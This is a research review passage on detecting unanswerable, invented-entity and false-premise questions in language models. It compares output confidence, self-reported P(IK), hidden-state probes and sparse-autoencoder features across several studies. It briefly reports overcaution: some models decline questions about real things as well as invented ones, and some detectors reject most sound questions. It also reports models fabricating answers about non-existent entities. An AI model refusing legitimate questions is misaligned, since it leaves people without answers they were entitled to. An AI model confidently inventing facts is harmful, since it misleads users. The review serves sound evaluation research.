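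The same assumption helps explain why output confidence has a low AUROC for answerability. For Gemma, it implies that a correct item ranks above an unanswerable one 72% of the time, but a wrong item does so only 45% of the time. Since 72% of Gemma's answerable items are wrong, the combined figure is 0.52, close to the 0.56 that Wagner measured. For Llama, the calculation gives 0.65 against a measured 0.67. It is less accurate for Qwen2.5-3B (0.49 against 0.62), where the trained classifier evidently found additional signal in the confidence features. A good part of the apparent failure to detect unanswerable questions thus comes from the models' low accuracy on answerable ones. A model that answered most of SelfAware's answerable questions correctly, with the same confidence scores for each group, would have a noticeably higher AUROC without being any better at recognising unanswerable questions.

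It also isn't clear why confidence is low on unanswerable questions. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the probability of an open-ended answer can be low just because there are many ways to phrase it. A question about what you would rather do, or what transport will look like in 2050, allows many more replies than a question about a date. Low confidence on SelfAware may reflect how open the questions are. If so, confidence would be little help in catching an unanswerable question that seems to call for a single short answer.

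Some of the higher scores may be deserved, because a model can confidently say that nobody knows the answer. Kazei found that refusals by Qwen3-1.7B were fluent and assertive, with high token probabilities. Wagner graded only the replies to answerable questions, so the 37% in the illustration is an upper limit on wrongful approvals.

### Training without the wrong items

Correct and wrong items might appear together at the top of the L because of the training labels rather than anything in the model. The labels used to train the answerability detector put both groups in the same class, so training favoured a direction that ignores the difference between them.

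Wagner tested this by training a new detector on only correct and unanswerable items. These groups differ both in whether an answer exists and in whether the model was about to give a correct one. If the model had a single marker that no correct answer was coming, the detector could have used it. It would then have classified wrong items, which were absent from its training, as unanswerable.

The wrong items scored closer to the correct ones than to the unanswerable ones. The new detector ranked a held-out wrong item above an unanswerable one 97 to 98% of the time. On a scale where the average unanswerable item is at 0 and the average correct item is at 1, the average wrong item was between 0.71 and 0.85. This answers the objection about labels, because nothing in the training specified where wrong items should score.

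However, the grouping was looser than before. The new detector ranked correct items above wrong ones 60 to 70% of the time, and the gap between correct and wrong items was widest in the largest model. The detector had evidently learned a little of the correctness signal along with answerability, and perhaps more in models whose hidden states predict correctness well. This resembles the tilted version of the two-dimensional example, where the directions partly overlap.

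The check doesn't rule out reliance on surface cues. SelfAware's correct and wrong items come from the same three datasets, while its unanswerable items come from other websites. A classifier that had only learned to tell encyclopedia and quiz questions from Quora-style questions would also have grouped the wrong items with the correct ones.

### How much the wording gives away

The main weakness of the SelfAware result is that much of the hidden state's performance can be achieved using only the words in the question. Wagner trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words a question contains but not their order, and has no access to the language model. It told answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for the hidden state.

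The problem looks even larger in newer work. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) reached 0.94 on 600 SelfAware questions with a word-based classifier that gives more weight to distinctive words. They then tried to remove the word information from the hidden states of six models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. They predicted as much of each hidden state as they could from the question's words, subtracted the prediction, and trained a probe on what was left. The AUROC fell from around 0.995 to between 0.81 and 0.92. The hidden states also separated answerable from unanswerable questions among those the word-based classifier got wrong, with an AUROC of 0.98 or 0.99.

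So vocabulary alone doesn't account for the signal, at least in these models, but the subtraction removes only what a list of words can predict. People can often recognise a philosophical question from its tone, and a language model's hidden state surely encodes tone too. Kamiński and colleagues make the broader point that SelfAware's answerable questions come from factual question sets while the unanswerable ones come from elsewhere. Because the label coincides with the genre, a probe that detects the genre would pass all these tests.

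Wagner's SelfAware detector did beat chance on questions about invented countries and on false-premise questions from *CREPE*, though by a smaller margin.

Wagner also tests matched claims about capitals, official languages and currencies, keeping the sentence form the same and changing the country. Scores from inside the model picked out the "unknown" claims with an AUROC of 0.80 to 1.00, compared with 0.42 to 0.55 for output confidence. But these claims are about real countries the model knows little about, such as the Comoros. The Comoros has a capital, so a question about it is answerable in the terms used here. The test is good evidence that hidden states show when a model lacks knowledge, even with the wording held fixed, but it isn't evidence about questions that have no answer.

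### Asking the model directly

A developer can estimate P(IK) without access to hidden states. Wagner asked each model whether it could correctly answer the question, yes or no, and used the probability of "yes" as P(IK). This requires no training, unlike the version from Kadavath and colleagues. It separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.88 on Gemma and 0.81 on Llama, but only 0.59 to 0.66 on the three Qwen models. The AUROC for P(True) ranged from 0.62 to 0.78.

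The model's output can therefore reveal a lot about answerability, depending on the model and how it is asked, so Wagner limits the negative claim to ordinary output confidence.

Gemma's average P(IK) was 0.77 on answerable questions and 0.24 on unanswerable ones. It got only 28% of the answerable questions right, so 0.77 is far too high as an estimate of whether it would answer correctly. Gemma was asked about correctness, but its "yes" seems to mean something closer to "this is the kind of question that has an answer". A developer who relied on these scores would turn away most unanswerable questions but approve many wrong answers.

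### The missing measurement

None of these results directly shows what a hidden-state correctness predictor does with a question that has no answer. A simple test would be to train a probe on correct and wrong items only, apply it to unanswerable items, and compare all three groups at a threshold chosen without the unanswerable ones.

The published work on these probes does not appear to report how a probe trained on correct and wrong items scores unanswerable questions. Wagner had such a probe and the hidden states needed to test it on unanswerable questions, but does not report those scores in the main text or the appendices. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested only on questions with answers. Kapoor and colleagues came closest with their plot, but their predictor took the answer as well as the question as input, and its training had altered the hidden states.

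Recent work on making correctness probes more general hasn't filled the gap. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, trained probes on trivia questions for three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. They added "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to detect whether that verdict was right. Each answer appeared equally often with both words, so question topic and answer length could not help the probe. This seems a promising way to keep surface cues out of a test on unanswerable questions.

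Bhandari and colleagues tested their probes only on two other sets of factual questions, HaluEval (AUROC 0.68 to 0.74) and PopQA (0.57 to 0.68). PopQA includes questions about ambiguous names, and the models often replied by asking for clarification. The automatic grader marked those replies as incorrect, so the evaluation included some questions without a determinate answer under the label "wrong".

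Wagner's detector trained without wrong items does give a hint about the result. Write μ_C, μ_W and μ_U for the average hidden states of correct, wrong and unanswerable items, and suppose that both classifiers simply use differences of means. The correctness direction is then w = μ_C − μ_W, and the direction from unanswerable to correct items is d = μ_C − μ_U. The gap between correct and wrong items along d is proportional to

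(μ_C − μ_W) · d = w · d,

and the gap between correct and unanswerable items along w is proportional to

(μ_C − μ_U) · w = d · w.

These are the same number. If an answerability detector trained this way scores wrong items somewhat below correct ones, the correctness predictor must score unanswerable items below correct ones.

In the two-dimensional example, the detector would place the average wrong item at 0.69 on the scale from unanswerable to correct if the unanswerable items were centred at (−1, −3), at 0.80 if they were centred at (0, −3), and at 1 if they were centred at (1, −3). The correctness predictor approves 16%, 50% and 84% of unanswerable items in these three cases. Wagner's range of 0.71 to 0.85 is closest to the values in the first two cases and well below the value in the third.

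The example suggests that a correctness probe would give SelfAware's unanswerable questions lower scores, on average, than questions the model gets right. This is only an informed guess, because Wagner's classifiers were logistic regressions, for which the equality holds only approximately, and the distances between real groups may be quite different from those in the example.

The experiment would need little computing power or training data. Wagner did all the scoring on a laptop, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues obtained robust correctness directions from as few as 160 trivia questions. Interpreting the result would be harder. The probe's training would include no questions in the style of SelfAware's unanswerable ones, so a low score might be due to the unfamiliar style. To check this, an experimenter would need a fourth group of answerable questions in that style.

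### Which internal features predict correctness

It helps to know what a correctness predictor responds to inside the model. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to examine Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

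The models answered multiple-choice exam questions, and uncertainty was measured by how widely each model spread its probability over the four options. Features more active on uncertain right answers than on confident right answers counted as uncertainty features. Features more active on confident wrong answers than on confident right answers counted as incorrectness features. In Llama, 700 features passed only the uncertainty test, 255 passed only the incorrectness test, and 102 passed both.

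The researchers removed features by setting them to zero, and the effects differed by group. Removing a single uncertainty feature could lower Llama's accuracy by up to 10 percentage points. Removing incorrectness features had almost no effect. Removing 55 of the features that had passed both tests raised accuracy slightly, from 61.9% to 63.0%, and made the model far more confident. Patel and colleagues conclude that uncertainty and correctness are distinct inside the model.

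Their prediction results suggest a good deal of overlap. Using only three of the features that had passed both tests, all from one layer, the researchers predicted whether Llama's answer was right with an AUROC of 0.787, nearly as well as with the model's output uncertainty (0.805). The features that tracked only incorrectness were nearly useless for this. That category also depended heavily on the strict cutoffs for "confident" and "uncertain". When the researchers split at the median instead, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features stayed in it, and most of the others moved into the group that tracks both. They tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, so some may have qualified by chance.

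Wagner cites this work to support using two signals, but it separates uncertainty from error and doesn't test answerability, since every question had a right answer among the options. If the useful correctness features in other settings also track uncertainty, a correctness probe should reject unanswerable questions when the model is uncertain, as it seems to be on many of SelfAware's, and accept them when the model is confident.

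## Questions about things that do not exist

A missing answer is most likely to look like missing knowledge in a model's internal state when the question is about something made up. If the training text never mentioned a country, the model has nothing to retrieve about it, whether the country is tiny or invented. A question about the tiny country's capital still has an answer, while the same question about the invented country falsely assumes that the country exists. A correctness predictor that gives low scores to unfamiliar names would reject both questions, even if its training included no invented names.

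### How models respond to invented names

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*, wrote 2,078 questions about invented animals, foods, countries and other things, such as "What is the capital city of Eprurg?", and used the same templates to write 2,072 questions about real ones. Their benchmark, UnknownBench, also includes false-premise questions about real things and ordinary search queries in which an invented word replaces a noun. A 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model reported that Cristiano Ronaldo had scored 7 goals "in his Skewintenk". GPT-4, the best of the models they tested, refused 65.1% of the unanswerable questions across all three sets and 12.1% of the answerable ones.

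Newer models make the same kind of mistake. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) recombined parts of real names into 62,411 non-existent terms and entities, such as a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human", and tested six open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on the full set. When asked whether the thing existed, the models failed to deny it or express doubt 16.2% of the time. When asked what the name meant, which assumes the thing exists, they made something up 33.4% of the time. Overall error rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. Models that declined more questions about invented concepts also tended to decline more about real ones, so a low error rate partly reflects general caution.

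Jung and Gonen counted a concept as non-existent if a search of 3.4 billion documents found no mention of it. Their main evidence that a concept didn't exist was therefore its absence from a large body of text, much as it would be for a model. They conclude that invented concepts can stand in for rare real ones in studies of model behaviour, which makes sense if models treat the two alike.

Whether a model makes up an answer also depends on what the question asks about the invented thing. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters about invented subjects. They used 200 questions for each of 15 relations, such as a company's chief executive or a landmark's country. For some relations, a single linear formula approximately converts the model's vector for a subject into its vector for the answer. The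 better such a formula worked for a relation on real subjects, the more often the models made up answers for invented ones, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84.

A possible reason is that the formula produces a plausible answer for any name. For example, one model placed the invented star Bolo-03459 in Scorpius. Lu and colleagues measured only correlations, so they present this explanation as a hypothesis. But all the subjects were invented, so an unfamiliar name can't be the only thing that determines whether a model refuses.

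### Features for known and unknown entities

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked inside models for a signal that a name is familiar. They used sparse autoencoders, as Patel and colleagues later did. For a hidden state x, the autoencoder computes the feature activations a and then uses them to rebuild x:

a = f(xW_enc + b_enc),  x ≈ aW_dec + b_dec.

The function f sets every activation below a learned threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the number of active features. Each feature j has a direction d_j, which is a row of W_dec. The reconstruction adds each direction in proportion to its feature's activation.

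The group collected about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the Wikidata database and asked Gemma 2 models about their attributes, such as a player's birthplace. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The researchers discarded the rest. They then recorded which features were active at the last token of each name, and scored each feature by

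(share of unknown names on which it is active) − (share of known names on which it is active).

To find known-entity features, they reversed the subtraction. They ranked features by their lowest score across the four entity types and selected the highest, so a feature that worked only for films would not qualify. The best features were in the middle layers. They also found similar features in Llama 3.1 8B.

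To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers steered the model by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the hidden state, x + αd_j. They asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities of each type. Adding the unknown-entity direction raised refusals to almost 100%, and could also make the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Refusals became much rarer when the researchers altered the model's weights so that it could no longer write to that direction. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to answer a question about. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B, and in Llama the known-entity direction didn't reduce refusals.

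The features seem to work partly by controlling access to stored facts. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and some of them normally copy an entity's attributes from its name to the end of the prompt. Steering with the unknown-entity feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the model knew the entity.

The figure of almost 100% depends on a strong push, about twice the length of the hidden state, and on a count based on stock refusal phrases. Kazei steered the same model along a different refusal direction and found that 87% of the replies that began like refusals became complete refusals when the push was longer than the hidden state, but only 30 to 40% did when it was shorter. Kazei also cites later work that confirmed that known-entity features also suppress refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

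### Obscure or invented?

A developer may want to know whether an unfamiliar name in a question is obscure or invented. A web search could supply the capital of an obscure country, but if the country is invented, the model should say that it can find no such place.

The features that Ferrando and colleagues found are poorly suited to distinguishing entities that don't exist from real ones the model doesn't know. Every "unknown" entity used to select the features was real, so a question about its attributes had an answer. The unknown-entity feature was also active on altered titles such as "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". The same examples include Anthon, a real town in Iowa.

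The group also tried 283 real songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity feature was active on 53% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B and 76% in Llama, compared with 6% and 13% for the known-entity feature. This suggests that, at least for names, the models use a shared signal for unfamiliar things, whether real or invented. But the group didn't compare obscure and invented names matched for type and spelling, so some other feature might still separate them. The signal is also incomplete, since the unknown-entity feature was inactive on nearly half of the new songs in Gemma 2 2B.

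The feature might instead respond to unlikely spellings, which would flag many invented names without using the model's knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues checked this on ordinary web text and found almost no correlation between the feature's activation and the probability of the token. This check is weaker than it looks, because the feature was active on only about 0.5% of tokens. If the feature were either on or off, and the tokens that activated it were one standard deviation less probable than the others, the correlation would still be only about 0.07. They did find that these tokens tended to be somewhat less probable than average.

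In the chat version of an earlier model, Gemma 2B, they also looked for features that differed between right and wrong answers, leaving out refusals. The best feature, read before the model answered, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on ordinary text such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation". This is evidence that the signal for the model's own errors overlaps somewhat with the signal for information that is undisclosed or that nobody has yet, but they didn't test the feature on unanswerable questions.

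In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) compared real names with invented ones. They used the Pythia models because these were trained on a single public collection of text that they could search. For each real subject, they generated invented substitutes of a similar kind, such as Australian-sounding names for an Australian cyclist. A probe on the hidden state at the end of the name separated real names from invented ones with an AUROC above 0.90 in models with more than 2 billion parameters. The models still gave specific answers about the invented subjects.

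However, the real names were common in the training text. In the samples the group checked, the median count ranged from 112 to 1,989 across relations for real names, and from 0 to 2 for invented ones. A probe that measured only how often the model had seen a name would therefore do very well on this test. Testing whether a model represents existence separately from familiarity would require real names about as rare as the invented ones.

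### Two tests with countries

Wagner ran two tests on questions about countries. One compared ordinary factual questions about invented countries with the same questions about prominent real ones, on Gemma 2 2B only. Figures for output confidence were much lower in the other test, which used matched claims about capitals, languages and currencies. The table shows how well each score separated the two groups (AUROC).

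| Test and model | Items to be caught | Output confidence | Internal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented countries, Gemma 2 2B | Invented | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Capitals, Gemma 2 2B | Real but obscure | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Languages, Gemma 2 2B | Real but obscure | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| Currencies, Gemma 2 2B | Real but obscure | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Capitals, Qwen2.5-3B | Real but obscure | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Languages, Qwen2.5-3B | Real but obscure | 0.45 | 0.87 |

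The main difference is that the "unknown" countries in the matched test, such as the Comoros, are real. Before scoring any model, Wagner chose them by prominence, using fixed lists and a count of the Wikimedia pages about each country. The evaluation treats any verdict on a claim about such a country as an error, so a model that correctly accepted Moroni as the capital of the Comoros would lose credit.

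A plausible explanation is that the name "Comoros" appeared often enough in Gemma's training data for the model to treat it as a country and guess fluently, while invented names make its answers hesitant. Wagner similarly attributes the hesitation to the model recognising the invented countries as fictional. The result fits equally well if the model doesn't recognise the names.

The comparison groups differ too. In the matched test, half of the claims about better-known countries are false, and a false claim such as "Lyon is the capital of France" might lower output confidence, making the obscure countries harder to pick out. In the invented-country test, the real countries are all prominent, so the model probably answers most of those questions correctly. If so, the 0.90 mostly measures how well output confidence separates correctly answered questions from unanswerable ones, which is the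 easier comparison. If half of the real countries had been obscure, and confidence couldn't distinguish those from invented ones, the figure would be 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.70.

The internal scores aren't directly comparable either, because Wagner trained those in the matched test on other examples of the same relation, while the 0.76 for invented countries comes from a probe trained on SelfAware. A probe trained on the country questions and tested on SelfAware scored 0.64. Both figures are above chance, so the two kinds of unanswerable question seem to share something inside the model, although familiarity with the subject could account for part of it. Ordinary output confidence did better than the transferred probe on invented countries.

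Prominence doesn't seem to fully explain the internal signal for obscure countries. In 30 groups of capital claims matched by population, the measure of prominence did no better than chance, but the internal score still reached 0.96.

### When the stated confidence is always high

A system can miss questions about invented things entirely if its confidence measure hardly varies. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited the model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple lets developers use on its devices. They asked it 110 false-premise questions, including some about properties of non-existent entities, and 150 answerable ones. It made up answers to 69.1% of the false-premise questions and declined or challenged the rest. It wrongly declined only one of the answerable questions (0.7%). Three other small models, run through a hosted service, made up answers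 to between 7.3% and 26.4% of the same false-premise questions.

Pandey and colleagues had the model rate its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, because the developer interface doesn't give access to token probabilities. They called an answer confident if the rating was at least 80. On factual questions with answers, the average rating was 98.8, and the ratings ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. All the made-up answers to false-premise questions counted as confident, but almost any answer from this model would have. The audit therefore shows that these ratings can't be used to catch invented things, but it doesn't show how a trained correctness predictor would score the same questions.

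Repeated sampling worked much better. The researchers drew five answers to each question and had the system decline when the answers disagreed too much, with a cutoff tuned on separate questions. On 76 false-premise questions, confident made-up answers fell from 75.0% to 2.6% (two questions). On 103 factual questions, correct answers fell from 44 to about 24 and wrong ones from 59 to 5, based on the reported percentages. In this small sample, the filter blocked answers to false-premise questions at least as reliably as wrong answers to factual ones, but it also blocked nearly half of the correct answers.

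## False premises in questions people really asked

Most false premises in people's questions concern real things. The person asking has learned a fact about steam, insects or hard disks but got part of it wrong. The nouns in such a question are familiar to any large language model, so an internal signal for unfamiliar names would miss the false premise.

### Questions from a Reddit forum

Yu and colleagues took the questions for *CREPE* from the forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Annotators read each question with its most upvoted reply and judged whether the reply exposed a false premise in the question. If it did, they wrote down the premise and a correction. Two annotators worked on each question separately, and a third settled disagreements. *CREPE* has 8,466 labelled questions, and 26% of them have a false premise.

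One person asked how any action can happen if everything has an equal and opposite reaction, since the two ought to balance out. The false premise is that both forces act on the same object. They act on different objects, so they don't cancel.

Yu and colleagues sorted 50 of the false-premise questions by type. Fifteen misdescribed what something does, for example by assuming that power plants store current. Eleven gave something a property it lacks, and another eleven linked facts wrongly, often as cause and effect. Seven put the false claim in a separate clause, such as "If water has to be 100 to become steam". Only three assumed that something exists when it doesn't, as the questions about invented countries do.

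It isn't always clear whether a question has a false premise. An earlier study of the same forum found false premises in only 10% of questions, because it didn't count premises that the replies only partly rejected. One of the 50 questions, about why we can't make plastic decompose faster, turned out to have no false premise.

The main advantage of *CREPE* for testing detectors is that its questions with and without false premises come from the same people on the same forum in the same months, so wording does little to distinguish them. Wagner's bag-of-words classifier scored 0.87 on SelfAware but 0.59 on *CREPE*.

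### What each score detects

Wagner drew 500 sound and 500 false-premise questions, each at most 300 characters long, from the part of *CREPE* posted in the second half of 2019. He gave them to the same five models as before and again asked for an answer in a few words. The table shows how well each score separated the two kinds of question (AUROC).

| Score | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
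|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence, untrained | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Output confidence, trained classifier | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| P(IK) | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Direct premise check | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Hidden state, logistic probe | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Hidden state, difference of means | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
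| Hidden state, probe trained on SelfAware | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

Output confidence was close to useless. The test half had about 250 questions of each kind, so guessing would produce an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.55 about 95% of the time. Only the largest model's AUROC, 0.58, is clearly better than chance.

The direct premise check helped a little. Wagner asked each model whether the question rested on a false or mistaken premise and used the probability of "no" as the score. This did about as well as P(IK) or better on four models, but Qwen2.5-3B scored below chance because it answered "no" to nearly every question. P(IK) scored 0.66 for Gemma and 0.63 for Llama on these questions, compared with 0.88 and 0.81 on SelfAware. Much of what P(IK) detected on SelfAware was probably the type of question, such as a philosophical puzzle or a matter of taste.

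Probes on the hidden state did best, but their AUROC fell from almost 1 on SelfAware to between 0.69 and 0.78 on *CREPE*. The simpler difference-of-means method beat the logistic probe on every model, probably because the logistic probe had to fit thousands of weights to only a few hundred questions. Jafar and colleagues ran into the same problem with their error probes. Probes trained on SelfAware, which has no category for false premises, did nearly as well on *CREPE* as logistic probes trained on *CREPE*.

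Some of the hidden-state signal may still come from surface cues. A bag-of-words classifier is crude, and a stronger text classifier might detect differences in how people word questions about subjects they misunderstand. The threads have also been public since 2019, so the models' training data may include some of them, along with the corrections.

Label errors, by contrast, would make every detector look worse than it is. If a random 10% of the labels in each class were wrong, a perfect detector would score only 0.90, and a detector that scored 0.74 would score 0.80 with correct labels.

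These detectors would reject most sound questions along with the false-premise ones. Wagner set thresholds meant to keep the approval rate for false-premise questions below 15%. On held-out questions, the detectors approved 7 to 9% of those with false premises, but only 9 to 27% of the sound ones. For Llama, the figures were about 8% and 25%. On a forum where a quarter of the questions have a false premise, the Llama detector would reduce that share to about 9% of the questions it approved, but it would also reject three-quarters of the sound questions.

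### No correct and wrong groups

Wagner's *CREPE* results cover only the detection of unanswerable questions. The forum replies are long explanations that a program can't match against a list of accepted answers, so he had no correctness labels and couldn't separate the sound questions answered correctly from those answered wrongly. Every figure in the table therefore compares false-premise questions with all sound questions together.

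This affects how we read the result on output confidence. On SelfAware, Gemma's confidence scores implied that a question it answered correctly outranks an unanswerable one 72% of the time, and one it answered wrongly does so 45% of the time. Suppose the same held on *CREPE*, and Gemma answered a fifth of the sound questions correctly. The AUROC would then be 0.2 × 0.72 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.50, which is what Wagner measured for the trained classifier. An AUROC of 0.50 could therefore mean that Gemma is as confident about false-premise questions as about those it answers correctly, or that it is unsure about nearly everything when it has to explain physics in a few words. Wagner takes the first view, that the models answer both kinds of question equally fluently, but the AUROC alone isn't enough to tell which is right.

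A hidden-state probe needs correctness labels only for training, so one trained on SelfAware items labeled correct or wrong could still score the *CREPE* questions, but Wagner reports no such scores.

### Confident approval

Qwen2.5-7B's average score on the premise check was 0.93 for sound questions and 0.84 for false-premise ones, where the maximum score of 1 means the model is certain that nothing is wrong. Because no score can exceed 1, an average of 0.84 means that at least 68% of the false-premise questions scored above 0.5. A developer who used 0.5 as the threshold would approve all of these, even though the model was asked specifically about false premises.

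The models' replies are consistent with this. When Wagner simply asked for an answer, neither Llama-3.1-8B nor Qwen2.5-7B explicitly contested any of 120 false premises. But he had asked for a few words and cut the replies off at 24 tokens, which left little room for an objection. His detector also recognised only set forms of denial. One person on the forum asked how martial artists punch cement blocks without breaking their hands, and the top reply was that the blocks are not very strong. A model that answered "the blocks are weak" would have corrected the premise, but the detector would have missed it.

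Some false premises also matter little to the answer. Another person asked how insects survive the winter when they have such a short lifespan. Some insects live longer than the question assumes, but an explanation of how insects get through the winter would still be useful. The figure of zero therefore overstates how often the models failed the person asking. When told to point out false assumptions, the models objected often, but they also objected to sound questions, so Wagner then used a detector to choose which questions should get that instruction.

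### Familiar parts, wrongly joined

The model may answer these questions fluently because it was trained on a lot of text about the topic. Newton's third law appears thousands of times in that text, and the question about balanced forces contains nothing unfamiliar. The mistake is in how the question combines familiar ideas. If a correctness predictor's score rises with familiarity, the score will be high for such a question, as in the bottom row of the earlier two-dimensional example.

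Ashuach and colleagues found that names and nouns alone accounted for much of their correctness probes' success on factual questions. Gemma 2 2B's output confidence separated invented countries from prominent real ones with an AUROC of 0.90, but its untrained confidence reached only 0.49 on *CREPE*. This may be partly because invented names are unfamiliar, whereas *CREPE* questions include familiar subjects such as steam and insects. The country test was probably easier for other reasons too.

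Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, tested the first half of the explanation, that a model can know the relevant fact and still accept a false premise. They collected facts about prizes and films and kept only those that Llama-2 chat models gave correctly when asked. They then changed one detail of each fact and wrote a question that assumed the altered version was true. For example, Albert Einstein won the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics, and a question might ask why he was awarded the 1920 prize.

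The models did badly on these questions although, by design, they had answered every direct question correctly:

| Model | Film questions | Prize questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 46.5% | 14.4% |
| Llama-2 13B | 24.3% | 4.8% |

The 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on film questions varied with the wording, from 52% with one template to under 1% with another. Yuan and colleagues counted a reply as right only if it contained the true detail, so a reply that Einstein didn't win in 1920 would have failed if it didn't mention 1921. The models therefore probably accepted false premises somewhat less often than these figures suggest. Still, missing knowledge can't explain the errors.

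The group looked for the cause inside the models. They ran each question normally and again with the false detail replaced by a placeholder such as "XX". They then repeated the normal run, but replaced one attention head's output with its output from the placeholder run. They measured how much this changed the model's preference for the true fact in a fill-in-the-blank sentence. A few heads, mostly in the first half of the layers, had much larger effects than the rest. In the examples they examined, these heads attended mainly to nearby words and not to the connection between the false detail and the subject.

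Silencing five of these heads at the position of the false detail raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on film questions from 46.5% to 77.7%. Silencing randomly chosen heads left it at 46.2%. This fits the idea that the model processes the false detail without checking it against stored facts about the subject. However, silencing the heads may partly block information about the false detail, making the question more like the direct one. The model would then retrieve the true fact without detecting any conflict.

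One of the group's results seems to contradict the familiarity explanation. They report that the models were more uncertain when they accepted a false premise, and that a measure of uncertainty predicted these errors in the larger model with an AUROC above 0.9. If uncertainty predicts these errors that well, a confidence score ought to catch false premises.

The way they computed the measure undermines this. They drew several answers to each question, grouped all the correct ones together, and put each incorrect one in its own group. Calculating the measure therefore requires knowing which answers are correct, but that is what it was supposed to predict. Two simpler measures that didn't use this information did far worse. The test also compared false-premise questions only with one another, so it doesn't show whether the models were less certain about them than about sound questions.

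Yuan and colleagues provide good evidence that a model that has learned a fact can still fail on a question that contradicts it, at least for two older models and questions built from templates. They didn't test whether familiarity raises a correctness predictor's score. An experimenter could test this with pairs such as "Why does ice float on water?" and "Why does ice sink in water?", which share a topic and almost all their words. If the predictor gave both questions a high score while an answerability detector separated them, the familiarity explanation would be well supported.

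The moderate success of the hidden-state detectors on *CREPE* is compatible with this explanation. A model's hidden states may contain at least a weak signal that the parts of a question don't fit together. A detector trained on false premises can learn to use that signal, but training only on answerable questions does not push a predictor to do so.

### Newer and larger models

Larger commercial models still accept many false premises, though the rate varies widely by model and test. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge into queries with five levels of presupposition, from a neutral question to a demand for an article, with citations, supporting the claim. They tested six models in December 2025 and used another model to judge whether each reply agreed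 with the claim.

With reasoning on, the rate at which models failed to dispute false claims ranged from 26% of replies (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 42% (GPT-OSS 20B). These averages include the neutral questions, which assume nothing, and count noncommittal replies as failures. For the strongest demands, the failure rate ranged from 37% to 70%.

Reasoning improved overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but part of the improvement on false claims may come from a greater tendency to call any claim false. Qwen 3 8B's accuracy on false claims rose from 54.7% to 67.2% when it reasoned first, while its accuracy on true claims fell from 76.8% to 69.8%. But Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both.

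The reasoning text may contain some warning signs. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 replies in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B supported a false claim, and found expressions of uncertainty in the reasoning for 57% of them. The final replies tended to sound confident. A predictor that read the reasoning could perhaps use this, but the group didn't count how often uncertainty also appeared before replies that correctly supported a true claim, so we can't tell how well the predictor would distinguish the two kinds of reply.

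In April 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on false premises for the model's system card, the report that accompanies its release. Mythos Preview rejected 80.0% of them, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card's results. Anthropic had made the test harder than in earlier system cards, so these figures can't be compared with older ones.

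*BullshitBench v2*, by a developer who goes by petergpt, has 100 nonsense questions. A panel of three models sorts each reply into clear pushback, a partial challenge, or acceptance of the nonsense, according to Steel.dev, a site that tracks AI benchmarks. In May 2026, the chat version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 clearly pushed back on 34 questions, partially challenged 39, and accepted the other 27.

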